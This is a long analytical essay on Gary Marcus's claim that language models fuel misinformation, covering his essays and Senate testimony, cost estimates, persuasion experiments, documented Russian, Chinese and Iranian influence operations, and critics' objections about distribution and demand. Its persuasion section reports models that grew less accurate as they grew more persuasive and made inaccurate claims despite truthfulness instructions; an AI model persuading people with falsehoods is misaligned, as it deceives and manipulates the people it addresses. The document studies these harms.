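# Gary Marcus's claim that large language models are jet fuel for misinformation

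## What Marcus argued, from 2022 to 2024

A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from huge amounts of text and then writes fluent text on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, runs on one. Within weeks, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was warning that such systems push the cost of producing plausible falsehoods towards zero, and that this endangers elections and public trust. LLMs are often called "jet fuel for misinformation" to sum up this claim, though Marcus himself used the images of a tidal wave and, later, machine guns.

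Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how children learn language, founded an AI company that he later sold to Uber, and has criticised the methods behind today's chatbots for decades.

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Marcus often uses the two words interchangeably. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal played a harmless one, a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written, to open a May 2023 hearing at which Marcus testified.

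### The essay of December 2022

Marcus first made the argument at length in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, published in his newsletter. He attributed the threat to a combination of three facts. LLMs are unreliable because they make errors of reasoning and fact, and because they hallucinate, meaning they confidently state things that are untrue. One chatbot, asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, answered that porcelain helps to balance the nutrients. LLMs are also easy to automate, which lets anyone produce misinformation on an unprecedented scale, and they cost almost nothing to run.

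For the third fact, Marcus compared the price of a language model with the spending of Russian troll farms, organisations that pay people to run fake accounts. The troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election. By late 2022, Marcus wrote, a buyer could own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000, and the price would fall further.

The two figures in this comparison measure different things. A troll farm's monthly spending pays for people who open accounts, post, reply and try to build a following. A model replaces the writing part of that work, and Marcus did not estimate how large that part was. The saving would be enormous if writing took up most of the budget, but if it took up a tenth, even a free model would cut spending by only a tenth.

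He pointed to two recent events as signs that the wave of misinformation had already arrived. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, its language model for scientific text, three days after releasing it, following reports that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because too many of them were wrong. Neither event involved a propagandist. Marcus acknowledged that the people pasting bad answers into Stack Overflow mostly meant well, but he worried about sites where users meant harm.

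In the most original part of the essay, Marcus argued that hallucination, a language model's tendency to get things wrong, is for the propagandist "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He drew on a 2016 report by RAND, an American research organisation, about the Russian style of propaganda that RAND called a firehose of falsehood. In Marcus's summary, this propaganda works by volume and aims to create uncertainty. Its operators want a public that no longer knows what to trust, so it hardly matters if one claim contradicts the next.

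That holds for an operation that wants to cause confusion. It holds less well for one that wants voters to believe a particular story about a particular candidate, because the accounts have to agree with each other and erratic output makes that harder. Marcus did not distinguish between the two cases.

The magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery soon reprinted the essay as Marcus (2022), *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, and Scientific American ran an edited version, *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. Marcus originally wrote that LLMs were "on a path" to reducing the cost of disinformation to zero, but the edited version states that they reduce it to zero. It also adds a demonstration by Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. The reply cited a study in the *Journal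 of the American Medical Association* that had supposedly found that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 people out of 100. ChatGPT had invented both the study and the number.

### From half a million dollars to the machine guns

Two months later, in *Two frightening things before breakfast*, Marcus wrote that his half-million-dollar estimate had been wrong "by three orders of magnitude". David Rozado, a researcher who had measured a left-leaning tendency in ChatGPT's answers, had retrained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to lean right, and Marcus reported that this cost around $500. The troll farm would spend that much in about twenty minutes, compared with two weeks for the original estimate. Rozado had adjusted an existing model, which is a smaller task than building one, but that may be enough for a propagandist who only needs a political slant.

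Marcus brought the warning to a wider readership in a March 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. That December, in an interview with Beres (2023), *AI's 'Fog of War'*, he recalled that at the time of the essay he had been very worried that bad actors would get hold of these systems and deliberately create misinformation. He saw hallucinations as a separate problem, which he thought had not changed either.

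In April 2023, just after Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI, McCarty Carino (2023) asked him for his most immediate concern in *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says*. He replied that the 2024 election was "going to be a train wreck". He described fake news stories that look as if they come from real publications, with photographs and several paragraphs of text, in so many variations that they "flood the zone" and people end up believing nothing. He also said that misinformation might already have risen, "but we don't really know", because it is hard to measure. His later, more forceful statements tend to leave out this caveat.

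At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Marcus told senators that the new systems "can and will create persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before". He said outsiders would use them to affect elections, insiders would use them to manipulate markets and politics, and democracy itself was under threat. His written testimony contained a story by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, about leaked documents showing that extraterrestrials were secretly manipulating the US Senate. The official transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains no mention of aliens in his spoken opening, although CMSWire's *OpenAI CEO Testifies on AI Safety and Ethics at US Senate Hearing* reports that he opened his testimony with them.

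Marcus returned to the alien story in his September 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. He wrote that a friend had produced it with ChatGPT in a few minutes. It included nonexistent officials at the FBI and the Department of Energy, invented quotations from Elon Musk, and a leaker called "Patriot2023". In the book's version, Musk complains of extraterrestrial sabotage on 1 June 2023, two weeks after the hearing for which the friend wrote the story. The story shows that ChatGPT can produce misinformation with little effort and imitate its style, but it isn't evidence that anyone would believe such a story or even see it. Marcus himself called it tongue-in-cheek.

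Marcus used his strongest wording of the period in the book, where he called generative AI systems "the machine guns (or nukes) of disinformation" because they make it faster, cheaper and more pitch-perfect. His forecast was milder than the train wreck he had predicted in April 2023. He now thought it a "safe bet" that AI-generated propaganda would influence many of the 2024 elections in one way or another, a prediction that a single fake robocall might satisfy. The early cases he listed included a deepfake recording that may have turned the 2023 election in Slovakia and cloned Joe Biden voices that told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, the attorney Michael Rosen objected that Marcus gives little evidence that AI fakes do more damage than the distortions people have long produced by hand.

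### The argument in four premises

Marcus never laid the argument out step by step. Pieced together from these texts, it has four premises:

1. The cost premise: LLMs make plausible falsehoods almost free to produce in any quantity.
2. The adoption premise: propagandists and fraudsters will use LLMs at scale.
3. The reach premise: when people produce more falsehood, more people see it and it affects them.
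4. The doubt premise: sheer volume does harm by making people unsure what to trust, even if nobody believes any single falsehood.

Marcus concludes that LLMs endanger elections and public trust. His claims about cost and adoption, taken together, show only that there will be more false text. To show that this text would damage an election, he must also show that it reaches voters or creates doubt.

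Marcus argued mostly for the cost premise, using the troll-farm figures, Rozado's $500, Oakley's vaccine text and the aliens. His case for adoption rested mainly on a sensible inference from motive. In 2022 he wrote that states that already produce propaganda are unlikely to lay down a new weapon voluntarily, and that swindlers can use LLMs to build rings of fake sites around dubious medical advice. By the Senate hearing he could also cite a first count from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which had found about 50 websites that bots were already generating.

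Marcus's texts support the doubt premise better than its vagueness might suggest. The premise rests on the firehose account and fits how some scholars define disinformation. *Brief History of the Disinformation Age* includes a general state of confusion and "informational paralysis" among disinformation's goals. In *Information pollution reaches new heights*, Marcus warned that without quick action "nobody will believe anything". He gave the Senate a concrete example, saying a lawyer had told him days earlier that defendants were starting to claim that plaintiffs had made up evidence which was in fact legitimate. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. A person can gain this advantage without any successful forgery, as long as the public has heard how easy forgery has become.

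Marcus argued least for the claim that more misinformation would reach more people. In February 2023 he added briefly that the tools for spreading automatic misinformation were getting more efficient too. In an essay about the future of search engines, he described circles of fake websites that back each other up to climb the search rankings. Such sites can reach readers this way, though he was chiefly concerned with the harm to Google. *Taming Silicon Valley* gives the fullest account, in which social media companies learned that misinformation keeps users engaged, and so they profit from propaganda and distribute it. Together these remarks outline a mechanism, but it is mostly the one by which falsehoods already spread before LLMs. They do not show that a thousandfold increase in supply would bring anything like a thousandfold increase in readers, since the number of hours people spend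 reading stays about the same. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) cites Marcus as a source for the argument from increased quantity. His case that quantity will increase is strong, but the consequences of that increase are the least clear part of his argument.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest of the witnesses at the hearing to naming the gap. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that ChatGPT is a "single-player experience". A user generates text alone, and the text then still has to spread through social media or some other channel. Altman had an interest in directing attention to the platforms, but his observation is correct. Marcus did not address it that day. He and several co-authors did so much later, in a revised argument based on AI agents that also spread the text they generate.

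The doubt premise doesn't fully resolve this difficulty either, because misinformation that nobody sees can't confuse anyone. Doubt can spread among people who haven't seen fakes themselves, as the lawyer's story suggests, but then part of the damage comes from people hearing that fakes are everywhere, including from warnings like Marcus's.

### Accidents, lies and weak reasoners

Marcus also complained that chatbots produce false text when nobody wants them to, a separate problem from propaganda. His standard example was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom a chatbot falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. In a podcast transcript published by Aventine, Marcus explained that Turley has written about harassment, so his name and the words "sexual harassment" appear near each other in articles, and the model strings them together. The conceptual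 paper *New sources of inaccuracy* likewise describes hallucinations as a product of predicting the next likely word, with no intent to deceive.

Klobuchar described how her staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the draft sent voters to 1234 Elm Street, a made-up address. A volunteer could have posted that by mistake, or a saboteur on purpose. A more accurate model would help the volunteer but do little to stop the saboteur, who can simply ask for a wrong address.

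Marcus has long held that LLMs reason badly, and he also thinks they are dangerous, a combination critics sometimes find odd. The two views are consistent because propaganda has to sound right, which is what these systems did best. He called ChatGPT a "pastiche machine", and in September 2024 he told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that people were obviously using such systems for disinformation campaigns and that the systems could neither reason nor check facts. The danger he described also comes from people. When McCarty Carino suggested that malicious humans worried him more than malicious machines, he called that "100% true". In a book extract in Fortune (2024), he accused AI companies of talking up imminent doom to draw attention away from nearer harms such as misinformation.

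Marcus overstated the link between LLMs' inability to check facts and the danger of misinformation. In *Scientific American*, he argued that LLMs lend themselves to mass misinformation because they have no mechanism for checking truth. That explains accidental falsehoods, but to produce deliberate ones a model only has to follow its user's instructions. A model with a perfect grasp of the facts could still write falsehoods on request, and probably better ones. His criticism of how the models of 2022 to 2024 reasoned could therefore become outdated while his warning about propaganda remained valid.

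### What he wanted done

Marcus's remedies changed little. In December 2022 he asked social media companies and search engines to remove misleading automatic content and expel users who regularly post it. By the following year he wanted a label on everything that AI generates, which he called almost the least one could ask for. In written answers to senators, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), he added licensing and watermarking, a hidden signal in a system's output, so that investigators could trace harm to the system behind it. He also wanted companies to be liable when their tools are used to mass-produce harmful misinformation. He proposed something like libel law for the people who spread it, with penalties only above a threshold of malice and volume, such as a certain number of false items a month. He wanted platforms to verify that account holders are human without revealing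 who they are. He also called for a new kind of AI that could check facts by joining language models to databases and explicit reasoning, and he repeated that call in an op-ed with NewsGuard's co-chief executive, *Would you be able to recognize AI misinformation?* (Crovitz and Marcus). Platform bans and account checks, if they work, make falsehoods harder to spread without changing the cost of writing them.

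## Whether language models make convincing falsehoods cheap, and who has used them

### The price of a million posts

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of buying articles for an influence operation with the cost of generating them. A Chinese content service charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day cost about $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini model, at 2024 prices, would write 300 articles of that length for 30 cents.

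At the same rates, one million social media posts of 100 words each would cost between $125 and $200 to generate, since thirty cents bought between 150,000 and 240,000 words. Human writers at the Chinese service's rate would charge between $1.9 million and $3 million. The Russian troll farm that Marcus used as his yardstick had a budget of more than a million dollars a month, of which $200 is less than 0.02%.

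This estimate is rough, because every short post needs its own instruction, which adds to the total, and a propagandist might prefer a more expensive model. But even at a hundred times the price, the posts would cost no more than $20,000, about 2 percent of the troll farm's monthly costs. Some operators would pay no fee, since Williams and colleagues found that several small models that run on an ordinary computer produced text roughly as convincing as that of much larger ones.

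The sum leaves out the accounts, the staff and the audience. Williams and colleagues also give figures that allow a rough estimate of what the text was worth to the troll farm. At its height in 2016, the troll farm had about 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. At $15 apiece, a generous rate for tweets and memes, all of it would have cost around $65,000 a month, less than 7 percent of the troll farm's budget. The budget and output figures come from different sources and may not cover the same work, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Still, the estimate suggests that the troll farm spent most of its money on something other than text.

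### Whether readers believe the text or spot it

Cheap text supports Marcus's premise only if it is also plausible. In the early experiments, even GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than any a propagandist would choose now, wrote text that was plausible enough.

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people a mix of real tweets and tweets by GPT-3 on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. Participants correctly judged 92 percent of the false tweets written by people and 89 percent of those written by GPT-3, a real but small difference. The gap was much wider for accurate tweets, where participants recognised 84 percent of GPT-3's as true but only 72 percent of those by Twitter users. They did about as well as chance at telling which tweets GPT-3 had written.

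Longer texts gave a similar result. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns, and had GPT-3 write new articles on the same subjects. One of the propagandists' claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among people who read nothing on a subject, 24.4 percent agreed with the propagandist's main point, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and picked the best of three outputs, agreement rose to 52.7 percent, higher than for the original propaganda.

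The original propaganda was a weak standard for comparison, since only 38.7 percent of readers found it trustworthy. Goldstein and colleagues also asked for opinions right after people read the articles, so the near-doubling in agreement is weak evidence of what they would think a week later. The comparison between machine-written and human-written articles is more reliable, because the study tested both in the same way.

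Williams and colleagues asked 13 models released between 2019 and 2024 to produce a false news story about an election, fake accounts to share it, the accounts' posts and the replies. Most of the models complied with most requests. The few that often refused also refused harmless requests about elections. In experiments with 2,340 people, participants judged 62 percent of the items by Meta's Llama 3 and 59 percent of those by Gemini to be human-written. On average, they judged items that people had written to be human-written less often.

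In 2024, the models were least convincing when they wrote false local information about voting, like the made-up polling address in Bloomington. Averaged across all 13 models, participants thought humans had written 44 percent of the false items about where and when to vote, compared with 53 and 48 percent in the two experiments about members of parliament. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

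The more often participants took a model's text for human, the more often they took human text for a machine's. The study's design partly explains this, since people probably assumed that about half the items were fake. But the result also fits the doubt premise, Marcus's worry that good imitations make people suspicious of the real thing.

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with a total of 4,829 participants and found that messages written by LLMs shifted opinions even on divisive policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Competent arguments persuade some people, even if they aren't unusually gullible about lies, and LLMs can write such arguments whether or not the facts in them are right.

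### When the model can answer back

Marcus wrote mainly about text that people read, but the largest recent experiments study conversations with language models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, whose task was to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

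A single 200-word message from a model moved opinion by roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it by roughly 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims the model made in the conversation mattered more.

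Across all the experiments, 81 percent of those claims were accurate, but the share fell as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinion by about 16 points, and that almost 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

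Falsehoods did not measurably help the persuader in these conversations, though they did not clearly hurt either. This complicates Marcus's remark that hallucination is a virtue for the propagandist, at least where the aim is to persuade.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested the same thing on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A short conversation with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates shifted preferences by more than political adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), this kind of imbalance appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

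A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Not every experiment has found that conversation helps, though. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample than earlier work, so their estimate of the benefit of conversation probably deserves more weight, but how much it helps is not settled.

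The bigger problem is that it is unclear how far these numbers apply outside a survey. A person in one of these experiments has agreed to take part, usually for money, and gives the model several minutes of attention while nobody argues the other side. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A post in a feed gets perhaps a second before the reader scrolls on, and it appears among friends' photographs and opposing opinions. The experiments measure how a text affects people who read it, but not how many people would read it.

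Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, since nobody knows how many people would choose to sit through a demanding political discussion with a machine. Some evidence suggests that people would. The participants stayed for seven turns when they could have left after two, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. But most of those people chose a familiar company's assistant. A propagandist has to attract them to a different one or disguise the chatbot as a person. Disguise would also help because a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found in experiments about economic misconceptions.

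The claim that LLMs make false text cheap to produce is about as secure as empirical claims in this field get. An LLM writes falsehoods that readers find roughly as plausible as a human propagandist's, for a tiny fraction of the price. This does not extend to the large effects from conversation, because a conversation needs a willing partner and an LLM does not make it cheaper to find one.

### What happened when a propaganda site switched over

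Marcus predicted that propagandists would adopt LLMs because they had a motive to. By late 2023, at least one had. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected almost everything the site had published and compared the months before and after 20 September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model. They could date the change because the site's operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles.

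Before that date the site copied stories, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and put its own name on them. Afterwards it had the model rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant its operators wanted. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even when Wack and colleagues left out a slow period just before the switch. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods and found no significant difference in how persuasive the articles were or how credible the site seemed.

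This study comes closest to a before-and-after test of Marcus's claim, and it partly supports him. A real propagandist adopted an LLM and then produced more material of about the same quality. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the site in the same month.

The model gave DC Weekly original wording, a consistent slant and a wider choice of sources. It did not save the site the cost of writers, because copying and pasting was already almost free. Output little more than doubled, even though another article cost next to nothing. If the price of text had been holding the operation back, one would expect a much larger increase.

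The operation did its damage with a dozen or so carefully invented stories, not with the rewritten articles. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one that claimed Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The articles rewritten in bulk from Fox News served mainly as background that made the site look like a newspaper, which helped the yacht story seem credible.

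### The bot farm of 968 accounts

The American government's best-known case involved a different use of AI, creating and running fake accounts. In July 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* announced a search of 968 accounts on X and the seizure of two internet domains. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of the software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later set up an organisation to use it, with the Kremlin's approval and money.

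The software used AI to invent the people behind the accounts, many of them supposedly Americans. The posts could be crude. A fictitious resident of Minneapolis, for instance, shared a video of Vladimir Putin talking about Poland's borders. So AI can also lower the cost of false identities, which the million-post sum leaves out. But the operators still needed their own email servers to register the accounts, and X had suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted. The Justice Department gave no figures for how many people saw the posts.

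The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out. States that wanted automated propaganda were already building it, and Marcus was right to expect them to adopt better tools as they appeared.

### What OpenAI has found among its own users

OpenAI has published reports since early 2024 on the propagandists and fraudsters it removes from its services. In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said that none of the operations in its latest report relied on AI alone (Michigan Public, 2024). He said AI increased their output and improved their translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

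Cases since then have been larger and more varied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports suggested an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The operation also ran Chinese models on its own machines. A single company's refusals therefore do little to stop a determined state, and its reports give only a minimum for how widely propagandists use LLMs.

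The same report describes a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none. OpenAI concluded that an account's popularity affected reach more than the use of AI did.

Two Russian cases from later in 2026 suggest the same thing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts. The posts typically got few views, but Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Most of the institute's research was copied rather than written by AI. OpenAI sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work from elsewhere on the internet. It put the operation at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures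 how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

In October, OpenAI reported a more successful operation, a Russian campaign in Latin America. It placed the campaign in category five, the highest it had yet given to an operation it disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also ran a fake research centre. Much of what it published seems to have been original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in the press under invented bylines.

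OpenAI sells the technology, so it has an interest in concluding that AI is not the decisive factor. But its cases are specific, and the category-five campaign is hard to explain if easily produced text is what makes campaigns succeed. That campaign used human researchers and a plausible institution, and used AI for the paperwork.

### Swindlers and content farms

Marcus also expected fraudsters to adopt LLMs, and the evidence fits that prediction better. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. It combined a flirtatious chatbot with human workers who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. OpenAI thought it likely that the scam defrauded hundreds of people a month, although it could not verify the scammers' own figures. The scammers bought targeted adverts to find people willing to talk to the chatbot.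 A scammer can recover the cost of adverts from a few victims, which makes them a much better investment for scammers than for a propagandist who needs to sway a whole electorate.

The most numerous adopters, though, may just want advertising money. MediaPost reported that NewsGuard's count of AI-written news sites grew from about 50 at first to 125 within weeks. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tally (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026), had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages by 17 March 2026. NewsGuard counts a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI text without much human oversight, looks like ordinary journalism and does not disclose its use of AI. Many of the sites earn their money from automated advertising, often from well-known brands that do not know where their adverts appear.

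The Decoder reported that the total had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year averages only about 125 new sites a month, so either growth had sped up sharply or NewsGuard had become better at finding the sites. The second is quite possible, because NewsGuard had just begun using an automated detector from Pangram Labs. Counts also depend heavily on who makes them. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 15,000 in French alone. Neither count measures how many people read the sites, and a site full of careless machine-written articles is not necessarily part of a disinformation campaign.

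The adoption premise holds, though "at scale" describes content farms better than state operations. Governments, scammers and ad-funded content farms all use LLMs, and they started within a year or so of Marcus's first essay. Content farms use them to produce text in bulk, much as he predicted. The state operations on record mostly use them as one tool among several, for translation, fake profiles, comments and office work, and still employ many people.

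## The objection that reach and demand set the limit

Marcus's critics mostly accept that language models make false text cheap to produce, but they doubt that more of it means more harm, for two reasons. The distribution objection is that a propagandist's main cost is reaching people. The demand objection is that most people don't want misinformation, so few would read it even if distributing it were free. If AI made it cheap to reach people, the distribution objection would fail, but the demand objection would still hold.

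### Distribution as the bottleneck

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the distribution objection in a March 2023 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar's suggestion that the cost of producing lies is not the limiting factor in influence operations. They thought spam might work the same way, because a spammer can easily write the emails but has to find the few people who will fall for them. They added that they could be wrong, and that people like Marcus would "no doubt have important counterarguments".

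That June, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an AI-generated picture on Twitter that seemed to show a bombing at the Pentagon, in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. The fake was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other. The local fire department soon debunked it, but it caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well. The hoaxer needed the blue check mark that made the account look like a news organisation, and the help of several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. In a summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

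The Pentagon hoax supports them, but it also shows that distribution can become easier. Twitter had made its check marks easy to get, which made it easy to look like a news organisation. In *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that distribution is the hard part, and noted that Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a single Chinese campaign. But he saw a similar risk in AI itself, because developers were already connecting it to tools that would make distribution easier. He described "persona bots", accounts that chat about an invented everyday life and only occasionally post something political.

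Kapoor and Narayanan did not extend their reassurance to every misuse of AI. Cloned voices and fake sexual images can ruin a victim without reaching a wide audience. For example, one employee sent 220,000 euros abroad because he thought his boss had authorised it.

### The test of the leaked model

Kapoor and Narayanan also proposed a test in their March post. Meta had offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers, but a week later someone leaked it, making it the most capable model yet available to the public. Many experts expected a surge of scams and disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slightly weaker models had been public for years with no documented malicious use, apart from a research study. Students and careless publishers had already misused language models in many ways, but without malice. If reports of malicious use stayed "conspicuously absent" over the next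 few months, they wrote, people should rethink the risk.

The reports came slowly. The propaganda site DC Weekly switched to an OpenAI model about six months after the leak, and the Justice Department announced its case against the Russian bot farm ten months after that. The early lack of reports did not mean that propagandists weren't interested. The leak may not have mattered much, since DC Weekly used a commercial model from a company that tries to prevent such use.

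The test was also a poor match for the argument, because it could show whether propagandists use LLMs but not whether LLMs win them more readers. A propagandist might well adopt a tool that saves a twentieth of the budget, even if it won no new readers. The cases that emerged support Marcus on adoption but do not answer the distribution objection.

### What free text is worth to a propagandist

The strength of the distribution objection depends on how much of an operation's budget goes to content. Suppose an operation spends 30 percent on content and 70 percent on everything else. If content becomes free, activity that used to cost a dollar now costs 70 cents, so the same budget buys 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 times as much. More generally, if content makes up a share *s* of the costs, free content multiplies activity by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). By the rough estimate given earlier, the Russian troll farm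 probably spent less than 7 percent of its budget on text, so even free text would have increased its activity by less than 8 percent.

The result changes if the accounts become cheap too. Suppose 50 of the remaining 70 cents pay for opening and maintaining accounts, posting and replying, and the other 20 pay for planning, adverts and servers. If AI makes the text free and cuts the cost of the accounts by nine-tenths, the same activity costs 25 cents and the budget buys four times as much. If the accounts were free, it would buy five times as much. An argument about AI agents that run accounts is therefore much stronger than one about text alone.

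Activity here means posts and replies, though, not readers. If the same people have four times as many posts to read, each post will get less of their time on average.

### Whether people want more misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that producing more misinformation would increase its spread only if it is now scarce or people want more than they can find. They see no evidence of either. False stories are plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that people's reasons for wanting them matter more than the supply. Attention is also finite, so only a limited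 number of stories can go viral, however many a model writes.

Simon and his co-authors also cite earlier research suggesting that, to shift the balance towards misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. The multiple is this large because misinformation is rare. If someone reads 100 reliable articles for every misleading one, and AI makes reliable articles 1 percent more appealing, that person reads one more of them. Misleading articles would have to become 100 percent more appealing to gain one extra reading too. For someone who reads 20 reliable articles for every misleading one, the figure would be 20 percent.

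The calculation treats all articles as interchangeable, but an extra accurate report about football doesn't correct a false polling address. A propagandist also doesn't have to overtake the news as a whole, because a few thousand votes can decide an election. The figure is therefore strong evidence against Marcus's worry that falsehoods will become so common that people believe nothing, but much weaker evidence against the danger of a few well-placed lies.

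Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out greater harm elsewhere. They also set aside the idea that chatbots might pose as people, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation, because they consider it speculative. That possibility looks more important now that large experiments have found that conversations with LLMs shift opinions.

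### What the Russian campaign of 2016 achieved

The most detailed evidence on reach and demand comes from a campaign that people ran by hand. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the troll farm that Marcus used for comparison. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected posts from the eight months before the election by accounts those users followed, to check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views.

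An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian posts in their feeds, but 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

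Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting, including decisions to abstain. They estimated that Trump lost 0.18 percentage points among these users because of the campaign, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. This range rules out a large effect but not a very small one.

The researchers could see which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones people read, and exposure was not randomly assigned. Much of the exposure comes from the feeds of only about 15 people, one percent of the sample. The result still held when the researchers compared people who had any Russian posts in their feeds with people who had none. The study does not cover Facebook or hacking.

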